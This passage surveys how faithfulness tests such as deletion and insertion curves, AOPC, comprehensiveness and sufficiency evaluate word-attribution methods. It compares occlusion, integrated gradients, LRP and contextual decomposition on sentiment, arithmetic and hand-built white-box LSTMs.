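If both tests replace missing words in the same way, deleting words from the lowest score up gives the same inputs as an insertion test in reverse order, because the words in $S_k$ remain after $n-k$ deletions. The two curves are then mirror images with the same area. Samek and colleagues also ran their test with the least relevant regions first and measured the area between that curve and the ordinary deletion curve. With a shared replacement, this area equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

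### AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which also comes from Samek and colleagues, averages how far the target score has dropped over the first $L$ steps of a deletion test:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(d_0 - d_k\big)$$

A high AOPC is good. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero, so leaving it out would multiply every AOPC by the same factor without changing any comparison. If the test runs until no words are left, AOPC and the deletion area always order rankings of the same text the same way, since both depend only on the sum of the $d_k$. If the test stops early, they can disagree, because the trapezoid rule gives the last point half weight.

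Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency with *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Both measures grade a selected set of words, called a rationale. An attribution method supplies one if the evaluator takes its $k$ highest-scored words:

$$\mathrm{comp}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus S_k) = d_0 - d_k, \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = v(N) - v(S_k) = i_n - i_k$$

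Comprehensiveness is therefore the drop in the deletion curve after $k$ words are removed, and AOPC is its average over several values of $k$. Sufficiency is the model's score on the full input minus the value of the insertion curve after $k$ words. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name.

### Three words, two of them substitutes

In an invented example, a model gives the target a probability of 0.9 when it sees all three words of a text. The probability stays at 0.9 without word 1 or without word 2, and falls to 0.8 without word 3. It is 0.8 with either word 1 or word 2 alone, 0.5 with word 3 alone, and 0.1 with an empty input. Words 1 and 2 are substitutes, as "dull" and "boring" might be in a film review. The table shows the scores for three rankings of the words. Swapping words 1 and 2 in any ranking does not change its scores.

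| | Better when | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Deletion area | low | 0.633 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| Insertion curve | | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Insertion area | high | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.633 |
| AOPC | high | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | high | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
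| Sufficiency, top two words | low | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The order 1, 2, 3 has the best deletion area because the probability can't fall far until both substitutes, words 1 and 2, are gone. The order 1, 3, 2 has the best insertion area because word 2 adds nothing once word 1 is back, so it is better to restore word 3 before word 2.

Neither ranking is simply wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that highlighted words can be read as those the prediction depends on or as those that are enough to produce it. The scores do not indicate which reading applies, and more careful measurement would not settle the disagreement, so the evaluator has to decide which reading matters for the use at hand.

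In this example, occlusion does worse than a random ranking on both tests. Removing word 1 or word 2 alone does not change the model's output, so both score 0, while word 3 scores 0.1 and ranks first. This order has a deletion area of 0.700 and an insertion area of 0.633, compared with an average of 0.689 on each test over all six possible orders.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, suggest that Value Zeroing, a relative of occlusion, should in theory be the upper bound on both tests when the tests record probabilities, since it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token. For occlusion, this holds for the first deletion, but later deletions act on a text that has already lost words. Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar case with four features, in which adding a feature never lowers the score.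 One of their three explanations assigns each feature exactly the drop in score caused by removing it alone. The two features it ranks highest give the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the three explanations.

Experiments on images show the same conflict between the two tests, including for IG and SmoothGrad. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared these two methods on three datasets. SmoothGrad had the better insertion score on all three (0.34 against 0.27 on ImageNet photographs), while IG had the better deletion score on all three (0.029 against 0.033 on ImageNet). These gaps are weak evidence for either method because they are small compared with the reported spreads, which were 0.23 or more for the ImageNet insertion scores. Still, a study reporting only one of the tests could have ranked either method first, depending on the test.

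*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such conflicts to the shape of the heatmap. Sharply concentrated maps do well in deletion, while maps that spread over the image do well in insertion because they add useful secondary information early. Part of the reason may be that neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), occlusion had worse insertion scores than a random ranking on three of four networks, measured on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

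Both works treat deletion as the more relevant test because its early steps, which influence the result most, stay close to the real input, while those of insertion stay close to an arbitrary empty one. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain a prediction on a real text. But it doesn't solve the problem of substitutes, because removing a word the model was using can still leave the deletion curve flat.

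### Only the order counts

The scores affect both curves only by setting the order in which words are deleted or inserted. Scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20 for the three words give the same areas as scores of 300, 2 and −5, even though the second set marks word 3 as evidence against the prediction. Arras and colleagues report that using the gradient norm instead of its square changed their maps of document topics but had no effect on their word deletion results.

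Completeness, which IG has and SmoothGrad lacks, therefore has no effect on the results of these tests. Evaluating the sizes of the scores requires a different measure, such as explanation infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison. Infidelity is computed by changing the input at random, using the scores to predict the change in the output, and averaging the squared error of the prediction. Multiplying all the scores by ten would generally make their infidelity much worse but would not change their deletion and insertion areas.

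A tiny difference in score matters a great deal if it changes the order in which two words are ranked. Huang and Chan blame this for the mediocre insertion results of their attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which spreads its scores so evenly over the text that a little noise can reorder many words. When scores are tied, the result depends on how the software breaks the tie.

### Choices that a study has to report

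The step size and the stopping point determine which part of the ranking affects the score. Huang and Chan remove 5% of the tokens at a time, in 20 steps. In a ten-word sentence, at least half of those steps can't remove another whole word. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most image studies continue to the last pixel, but others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. A test that stops early measures only the top of the ranking. Even in a full test, the top affects the score most, because a drop at the first step usually lowers all later points on the curve.

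Whatever replaces an input defines what it means for that input to be absent. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because restoring an oval region on a plain background could lead the classifier to identify it as a balloon. *TimeREISE* (2022), which applies the tests to time series, starts insertion from average values. For text, the options include dropping the word or replacing it with a zero vector, a mask token or another word.

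Sarpong and Commey distinguish two broad ways of defining $v(S)$. The first replaces the absent features with reference values, regardless of which features are present. The second averages the model's output over realistic inputs that contain the features in $S$. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not. The second avoids many of the strange inputs that the first produces, but it requires a good model of which texts are realistic.

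A study should also state whether it computes the ranking once or again after every step. In the three-word example, occlusion scores word 2 at 0 on the full text. After word 1 is deleted, word 2's score rises to 0.4, ahead of word 3 at 0.1. Recomputing the ranking can account for such changes, but it takes more computation, and the test then evaluates a series of explanations for progressively shorter texts instead of the one heatmap a user would see.

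The results also depend on which quantity is plotted on the vertical axis. Petsiuk and colleagues record a probability, while Arras and colleagues and *TimeREISE* record accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. In a two-class problem, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 has no effect on accuracy, but a further fall to 0.49 flips the prediction. Accuracy also depends on the true label, so it partly measures how well the classifier performs on shortened texts.

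Huang and Chan record flip probability, which is how often the predicted class differs from the one for the full text. This reverses the usual direction of both tests. Deleting important words should cause many flips, so a higher deletion area and a lower insertion area are better. On film reviews with the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, the deletion area was 0.262 for Value Zeroing and 0.168 for the plain gradient. The plain gradient was the worst of the nine methods compared, but a reader who assumed the usual direction would take it for the best.

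A random ranking is the control for all of these choices, since it goes through the same steps with the same replacement. Without it, a reader could not tell from a deletion or insertion area whether the ranking contained any information. Arras and colleagues averaged their random results over ten runs, and the standard deviation of the accuracy stayed below 1.5 percentage points. On Huang and Chan's film reviews, IG did slightly worse than chance on deletion, with an area of 0.169 against 0.177 for random scores, and clearly better than chance on insertion, with 0.128 against 0.172.

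### What changes for a language model

If a test drops a word altogether, the prefix (the text before the predicted word) becomes shorter and all later words move one position earlier, whereas a deleted pixel leaves a gap of the same size. In an LSTM, the hidden states before the deleted word stay the same, but every state after it is computed from a different $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, so all the later gates can change. The convolutional network of Arras and colleagues was less affected by this problem. It processed two neighbouring words at a time, so zeroing one word changed at most two of its windows.

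Dropping words and closing the gap also leaves fewer forget gates between earlier words and the prediction. Suppose each gate is 0.95 and the test deletes 20 words between an early word and the end. The early word's direct influence on the cell state then grows by a factor of $1/0.95^{20}$, or about 2.8, even if the gates at the remaining words do not change. Replacing a word with a zero vector keeps the number of steps the same, but the forget gate becomes $\sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, so the LSTM still discards part of its memory at the blank position. Deletion tests of the same ranking can therefore give different areas under the curve depending on whether they drop words or blank them.

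The last word of the prefix is a special case because deleting it can make the target word ungrammatical. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", deleting "Europe" leaves a prefix that ends in "expand in", where almost any verb would be ungrammatical. The probability of "are" falls sharply, so a ranking that puts "Europe" ahead of "companies" scores better. Yin and Neubig's contrastive target, the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", reduces this problem because it need not change much when both verbs become unlikely together.

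Each prediction a language model makes on a text needs its own ranking and curve. For a 100-word text, testing the prediction of every word after the first, one deletion at a time, requires 4,950 altered prefixes. An LSTM can avoid some of this computation by reusing the states from before the earliest deleted word in the prefix.

Many of these predictions also start from a low probability. For the second "ual" in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, even a perfect ranking could lower the probability by at most 0.0062. Such a prediction has little effect on an average over many positions compared with one that starts at 0.9. Log-probabilities give unlikely words more weight but have no lower limit, so a few extreme drops can dominate the average.

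## Word deletion on sentiment LSTMs and an arithmetic check

A year after the word deletion test on newsgroup posts, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar test to an LSTM. Jiwei Li and colleagues had trained this bidirectional five-class LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film-review sentences and phrases. The model correctly labelled 46.3% of the test sentences.

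Arras and colleagues compared LRP with the squared gradient norm on the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. They scored every word once, with the true class as the target, and deleted up to five words per sentence by setting their embeddings to zero. As with the newsgroup posts, they deleted the highest-scoring words first in correctly classified sentences, which should lower accuracy, and the lowest-scoring words first in misclassified ones, which should raise it.

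LRP had the largest effect on accuracy in both cases. On the misclassified sentences, gradient-based deletion again did worse than random deletion, because the gradient's unsigned scores are lowest for unimportant words. Deleting those words usually doesn't correct the prediction, whereas random deletion sometimes removes a word that caused the error.

Word lists from the same study illustrate the difference. With "very positive" as the target class, the ten lowest-scored words in the test set included "into", "that" and "of" for the gradient, and "wrong", "forgettable" and "nonsense" for LRP. Because the gradient's scores lack a sign, its ten highest-scored words also included "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while LRP's included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous". Deleting "mournfully" from a sentence that the LSTM correctly rates as very positive would probably strengthen the prediction.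 The lists alone are evidence only of plausibility, but the deletion results agree with them.

### How LRP and contextual decomposition handle gates

When an LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, the LRP rule from the 2017 study assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal. This signal-take-all rule is based on the idea that gates are meant to control the flow of information rather than carry it.

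Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, add a mathematical argument. They approximate the relevance of the product by $c \cdot \sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $c$ is a constant and $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values that enter the gate and the signal. They then look for the nearest point where this relevance is zero. The sigmoid $\sigma$ is never zero, so $z_s$ must be 0, and the nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged. Only the signal changes, so it receives all the relevance. The argument is exact if the signal uses a ReLU or no activation function, and approximate for tanh.

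Other rules give the gate a share of the relevance. The table shows how four rules divide a relevance of 1 in a hypothetical case where the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.5.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional to the values | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| Proportional to the absolute values | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The proportional rule divides the gate and the signal by their sum, as if the LSTM had added them. When the two nearly cancel, the resulting shares become very large. On the sentiment LSTM, the rule needed a stabilising constant of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

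Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, works forwards through the LSTM instead. It splits every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes only from a chosen word or phrase, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. The cell state splits in the same way. After the last word, the score is the dot product of $\beta_T$ with the output weights of the target class.

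Splitting the states requires splitting each activation function, whose input is a sum of up to four terms. CD gives each term its average effect over all the orders in which the terms could be added. For two terms, the first receives

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

With $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 3$, the first term receives 0.383 and the second 0.616, and together they give $\tanh(4) = 0.999$.

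Products of gates and signals then become products of sums. Suppose the chosen word contributes 0.2 to the input gate and 0.6 to the signal, while the context contributes 0.5 and −0.1. The product is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. CD assigns only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the word and the remaining 0.23 to $\gamma$, even though that remainder comes mainly from the word's own signal passing through a gate that the context opened. Under the signal-take-all rule, the signal would receive all of this product's relevance and pass it on to the inputs that produced it.

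CD needs a separate pass through the LSTM for each word. LRP scores all words with one forward and one backward pass.

### Removing up to three words

In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues tested more methods on the same LSTM and 1,849 sentences. They removed one, two or three words from a sentence and joined the remaining parts. Setting those words' embeddings to zero instead gave similar results.

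They reduced each method's result to one number by comparing its average effect on accuracy, $\Delta$, with two others:

$$\text{deletion score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Random removal therefore scores 0, and occlusion scores 100 when it measures the drop in the true class's probability. They chose occlusion for the upper end because it does almost the same thing as the test.

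When the highest-scored words were removed first, the squared gradient norm scored 35, gradient × input 66, CD 92, occlusion based on the logit instead of the probability 96, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule 97. The standard deviations were below 16 points, but still too large to rank the methods that scored above 90. The choice of LRP rule made a much larger difference. The proportional rule scored 15, while the absolute and half rules scored −1 and −3, no better than random removal.

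Removing the lowest-scored words first from misclassified sentences spread the results further apart. LRP with the signal-take-all rule scored 49, CD 36, gradient × input 31 and the squared gradient norm −18. Switching occlusion's target score from the probability to the logit halved its result from 100 to 50.

To correct a wrong prediction, the true class has to overtake the predicted class. Removing a word that supports the wrong class can do this without changing the true class's logit, and only a score based on probabilities captures that effect. LRP also explained the logit, so the fair comparison is with logit-based occlusion, which performs equally well. The 100 for occlusion partly reflects the advantage of explaining the probability instead of the logit.

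### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Since the correct scores for a sentiment classifier are unknown, Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs on a task for which they could state the answer in advance. Each input is a sequence of two-dimensional vectors, such as this invented one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.9 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two numbers in the upper row are the ones to add or subtract, and those in the lower row are irrelevant. For subtraction, the correct output is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The 0.8 should receive a score of 0.8, the 0.6 a score of −0.6, and all other positions zero.

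The LSTMs had one hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters. They were trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 vectors and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. Only about half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs reached the required accuracy, a mean squared error below 0.0001. Arras and colleagues collected 50 successful LSTMs for each task.

On the addition task, gradient × input, occlusion, CD and LRP with the signal-take-all rule all produced scores with correlations above 0.999 with both numbers. Each method also assigned more than 99% of the relevance (in absolute value) to the correct positions.

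Subtraction produced a very different result. The table shows it alongside the deletion scores for removing the highest-scored words first. For occlusion, the table uses the logit-based version because the arithmetic LSTMs output a single number rather than class probabilities.

| Method | Deletion score | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
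|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 96 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| CD | 92 | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP, half | −3 | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |

Occlusion, which was at the top of the deletion scale, put only a quarter of its relevance on the two numbers. Spreading the relevance evenly over 13 or 14 positions would put about 15% there. Gradient × input was clearly behind in the deletion test but almost perfect on subtraction. LRP did well on both tests with the signal-take-all rule and badly on both with the other three rules.

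### Why the two rankings disagree

Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the deletion test because it finds the word whose removal most lowers the true class's probability, and the test then removes that word and checks whether the prediction changes. Occlusion can still do badly when several words are substitutes for each other, but a test that stops after deleting three words is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

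The sentiment LSTM was also better prepared for missing words, because its training data at least included phrases as well as full sentences. The arithmetic LSTMs were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails on these models because removing one number produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion assigned three quarters of its relevance to positions where removing the vector leaves both relevant numbers in place. Every vector in the training data contains one number of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so replacing even an irrelevant vector with two zeros creates an input unlike any the LSTM was trained on.

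The range of the numbers may also explain why occlusion succeeds on addition. The addition task used positive and negative numbers, so an LSTM had to learn to ignore irrelevant numbers of either sign, and zero lies between them. The subtraction task used only positive numbers, so an LSTM could rely on every irrelevant vector containing a number between 0.5 and 1, for example to keep a gate open or shut. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to word order, because subtraction requires the LSTM to remember which number came first. The tasks differ in both respects, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

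If the LSTM does rely on the irrelevant numbers in this way, occlusion correctly shows that blanking them changes the output. The "correct answer" describes the subtraction task, but a network can solve that task on familiar inputs and still respond to unfamiliar ones in ways the task does not specify. Whether occlusion is wrong then depends on whether an explanation should cover unfamiliar inputs.

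Gradient × input has its own advantage in the arithmetic check. The gradient of $n_a - n_b$ is 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, so multiplying by the inputs gives $n_a$ and $-n_b$. The gradient also reflects only tiny changes around a familiar input. If a gate is saturated for every irrelevant number between 0.5 and 1, the gradient there is close to zero, which the check counts as correct. In the sentiment LSTM, the same insensitivity can give an important word a score close to zero.

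Arras and colleagues blame CD's result on saturated gates, which make CD's splitting of the activation functions inaccurate. Another reason could be how CD treats interactions. The LSTM subtracts the second number only because another number came before it, and CD assigns effects that depend on other inputs to $\gamma$, which does not count towards the number's score.

### How much can such a small task show?

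Arras and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on more complex tasks. Their later paper, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, confirms that it is not sufficient. There they report that LRP with the signal-take-all rule also gets worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more than one memory cell. They suspect that larger LSTMs use their gates to store the numbers. The rule gives gates no relevance, so it misses any information that travels through them.

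The same work includes a small game in which this happens. A player moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM without forget or output gates learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. It stored whether the player had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. With the signal-take-all rule, LRP gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The proportional and half rules, which had failed both earlier tests, gave relevance to the moneybag.

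It is less certain that a method must pass this check to be useful on larger networks. Arras and colleagues postulate that a method that works on large networks should also work on one with 17 parameters. This seems reasonable, but occlusion's failure depends at least partly on the network's training data. A classifier trained on many incomplete texts could still respond sensibly when a word is missing, so occlusion could give useful scores for it despite failing on subtraction. The failure is a good reason to check how a particular model handles missing inputs before relying on occlusion.

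The arithmetic check is more informative about the LRP rules. The proportional, absolute and half rules put at most 54% of the relevance on the correct positions in addition, and they came close to random removal in the deletion test. Two tests with different weaknesses therefore indicate that these rules are unsuitable for an ordinary LSTM, although the moneybag experiment shows that they can work on a modified one.

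### Where integrated gradients stands

The 2019 comparison left out IG because two earlier studies had found it inferior, one to CD and the other to LRP. Neither study used a word deletion test.

Murdoch and colleagues made the comparison with CD, using LSTMs trained on the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on Yelp reviews. They first correlated the word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. On the treebank's film reviews, the correlations were 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for IG, 0.51 for occlusion and 0.38 for gradient × input. On Yelp, they were 0.52, 0.47, 0.36 and 0.34, in the same order. IG was close behind CD and clearly ahead of the two methods that Arras and colleagues included. Arras and colleagues reject this measure because the linear model ignores word order and context, but they cite the study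 as grounds for omitting IG.

IG did much worse on phrases. Murdoch and colleagues looked for film reviews in which a phrase covering between one third and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. IG, whose phrase scores were sums of word scores, gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. CD scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for separating positive from negative phrases, compared with 0.61 for gradient × input, 0.58 for occlusion and 0.33 for IG. People labeled each phrase, so this tests plausibility. The LSTM may well treat "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" as part of a negative statement.

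IG was also difficult to set up. Murdoch and colleagues consulted its inventors, settled on a row of full stops as the reference input, and rescaled the scores for each review. Even then, numerical problems made the scores unusable for about 6% of the Yelp reviews.

The comparison with LRP comes from *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018). They tested whether the highest-scored word lay in the right part of a text assembled from fragments, or was the noun that determined the form of a verb. They recommended LRP, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input) and their own method, LIMSSE (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on short pieces of the text). They ran IG with an all-zero reference and 50 steps, fewer than its inventors needed for their LSTM translation system.

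A third study did include IG in a deletion test. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, proposed a method called REAT and tested it on an LSTM and two versions of the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. REAT credits each word with what it adds to the hidden state, reduced by what the network later forgets:

$$u_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = W_c\,(\alpha_T \odot \dots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot u_t)$$

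Here $u_t$ is what word $t$ adds, $W_c$ contains the output weights of the class, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the previous state that the network keeps at step $t$. For a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is one of the gates. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate it by $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$.

They took 142 film-review texts made of two clauses joined by "but", deleted the clause with the higher total score, and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability (a larger drop is better). They deleted clauses rather than single words because they found that removing an irrelevant word could lower the probability sharply just by making the sentence ungrammatical.

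| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| IG | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Gradient norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |

Of the six methods in the study, IG came second on the LSTM and fourth on both GRUs. The differences are hard to interpret because each text has only two clauses to choose from and Du and colleagues report no result for choosing a clause at random. Summing gradient norms also favours the longer clause, since norms are never negative.

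Du and colleagues also checked whether a positive word scored higher than a negative word in the same text when the target was the positive class. Gradient × input passed in 81% to 91% of texts, depending on the network and dataset, and IG in 33% to 59%. IG probably did worse because their IG scores had no sign. They describe IG as integrating the "vanilla" gradients, which they reduce to a norm, and do not mention multiplying by the difference from the reference input. In their example heatmap, IG also does not mark the negative word "absurd" as evidence against a positive prediction. If they did use norms, their results do not apply to the signed version of IG.

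Signed IG might still have trouble with the subtraction check. Its path starts from an all-zero reference and passes through inputs in which the irrelevant numbers have shrunk towards zero. These inputs, like the blank vectors that occlusion creates, fall outside what the arithmetic LSTMs were trained on.

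## Tests on LSTMs with a known correct answer

Arras and colleagues knew the correct answer to every addition and subtraction, but not how their trained LSTMs computed it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting every weight of four small LSTM classifiers by hand instead of training them. The classifiers' computations are therefore fully known, and all four solve their tasks perfectly.

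There are three tasks:

- **Counting.** Does a string of *a*s and *b*s contain more *a*s than *b*s? All symbols should receive scores of about the same size, with opposite signs for *a* and *b*.
- **Subsequences.** Does a string of *a*s, *b*s, *c*s and *d*s contain *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, in that order but with any symbols in between? The answer is True for *acb* and False for *aaa*. Only symbols that belong to such a subsequence should receive a score.
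- **Brackets.** Which closing bracket must come next? After "[([]" it is ")". The last unclosed bracket should receive the largest score.

Hao tested occlusion, gradient × input, IG with an all-zero reference input, LRP with the signal-take-all rule, and the plain gradient summed over the entries of each input vector. The target score was always a logit. Only gradient × input and IG on the counting task fully matched Hao's expectations.

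### Two LSTMs that always agree

Hao built two LSTMs for the subsequence task. The first works with counters. Four memory cells count the *a*s, *b*s, *c*s and *d*s, and three more count the symbols that complete a subsequence. The counter for *ab* follows

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(u\,x_{t,b}), \qquad i_t = \sigma(2m\,h^a_{t-1} - m)$$

where $x_{t,b}$ is 1 if the current symbol is *b* and 0 otherwise, $h^a$ is the tanh of the *a*-counter, $u = 0.7$ and $m = 50$. Before the first *a*, $h^a$ is 0 and the gate is shut. A single *a* raises $h^a$ to 0.54, which opens the gate to 0.98, and every later *b* then adds about 0.6. The logit for True is the sum of the tanh of the last three counters, and the logit for False is a constant.

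The second LSTM simulates a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to a new state with each symbol. Its state records which symbols have occurred and whether a subsequence is complete. The LSTM has one hidden unit for each combination of state and latest symbol, and only one unit is active at a time. The forget gate erases the cell state at every step, so the old state affects the new one only by determining which input gate opens.

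### One string, five methods

The string *aacb* contains *ab* twice as a subsequence, so Hao expected scores for both *a*s and the *b*, and none for the *c*. The table lists the scores for the answer True in string order, calculated from the published weights.

| Method | Counter LSTM (*a*, *a*, *c*, *b*) | Automaton LSTM (*a*, *a*, *c*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
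| Plain gradient, summed | 0, 0.49, 0.50, 1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 1.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 |
| IG (exact integral) | 0.13, 0.13, 0, 0.27 | 0, 0.37, 0.15, 0.12 |
| LRP | 0, 0, 0, 0.54 | 0, 0, 0, 0.64 |

On the counter LSTM, only IG gives the expected pattern. Occlusion almost misses the *a*s because the gate stays open when only one of them is blanked. Gradient × input misses them because the gate is saturated. LRP misses them because an *a* only opens the gate for the *ab* counter, and the signal-take-all rule gives gates no relevance. LRP missed the moneybag in the coin game of Arras and colleagues for the same reason. The plain gradient also measures how the output would respond to symbols that are not there, so it scores the *c* as highly as the second *a*, because a *b* in place of the *c* would also have completed *ab*.

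No method gives the expected pattern on the automaton LSTM, and three credit only the last symbol. Occlusion replaces a symbol with a zero vector, which sets the hidden state to zero. The LSTM treats that state as the start of a new string, so blanking the *c* also erases the information about both *a*s. Blanking the first *a* has no effect because *acb* still contains *ab*.

Hao found no obvious pattern in IG's scores for this LSTM, but the weights suggest an explanation. The input gates react to the previous state only if the active hidden unit exceeds 0.5. When IG scales the input to less than about 62% of its full size, the unit stays below this threshold, and the LSTM processes each symbol as if it were the first. The logit for True is zero on this part of the path, then jumps just beyond it. IG divides the jump between the second *a* and the *c* according to how the gates switch, which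 has little to do with why *aacb* is True.

### Deleting symbols until the answer changes

To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random strings with the answer True and repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol from each until none of the four subsequences remained. The table gives the average share of the string deleted before the answer changed (lower is better).

| Method | Counter LSTM | Automaton LSTM |
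|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient, summed | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |

IG is nearly optimal on one LSTM but hardly better than chance on the other, although both produce the same output for every string. A good result for IG on one recurrent model is therefore weak evidence about its performance on another, even if both models do the same task equally well.

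Word deletion often produces broken sentences, but every shortened string here is a valid input that both LSTMs classify correctly. Odd inputs in the test itself therefore can't explain a method's poor result. The attribution methods do use unfamiliar inputs internally, though. Occlusion uses zero vectors, and IG uses fractions of symbols.

Hao recomputed the scores after every deletion, which helps occlusion on the counter LSTM. After one *a* is deleted from *aacb*, blanking the other would change the answer, so occlusion can now give the remaining *a* a nonzero score.

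Occlusion's lead on the automaton LSTM may also depend on how the software breaks ties. In each string, occlusion gives zero to the symbols before some point and practically equal nonzero scores to all the rest, as in the table for *aacb*. The first symbol with a nonzero score always begins a subsequence, so choosing the earliest of the tied symbols always deletes something relevant. Choosing the latest would delete symbols from the end of the string, as LRP and gradient × input do on this LSTM, and those two methods perform no better than random deletion.

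### When saturation empties a heatmap

Hao also varied $u$ in the counter LSTM, using the string *accb*. A larger $u$ brings the value added to each counter, $\tanh(u)$, closer to its limit of 1. At $u = 8$, the gradient × input heatmap was blank. IG still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

IG's heatmaps looked clearly different at $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although $\tanh(u)$ differs by less than 0.001 between these networks. In theory, gradient methods should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Hao concludes that this property does not hold in practice for nearly identical networks.

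The differences between the three networks' IG scores must come from approximating the integral with a sum, because the exact integral gives practically the same scores in all three, about 0.50 for the *a* and 0.26 for the *b*. The symbols enter this LSTM only through the product $u x$, so IG follows the same path at every $u$ and goes further along it when $u$ is larger. The extra distance adds almost nothing because the output is flat beyond $u = 8$. With 50 steps at $u = 64$, for example, the first step jumps past the point where the gate opens, so the *a* scores almost 0 and the *b* about 0.19. These scores add up to 0.19 instead of 0.76, an error that the completeness check recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues would expose.

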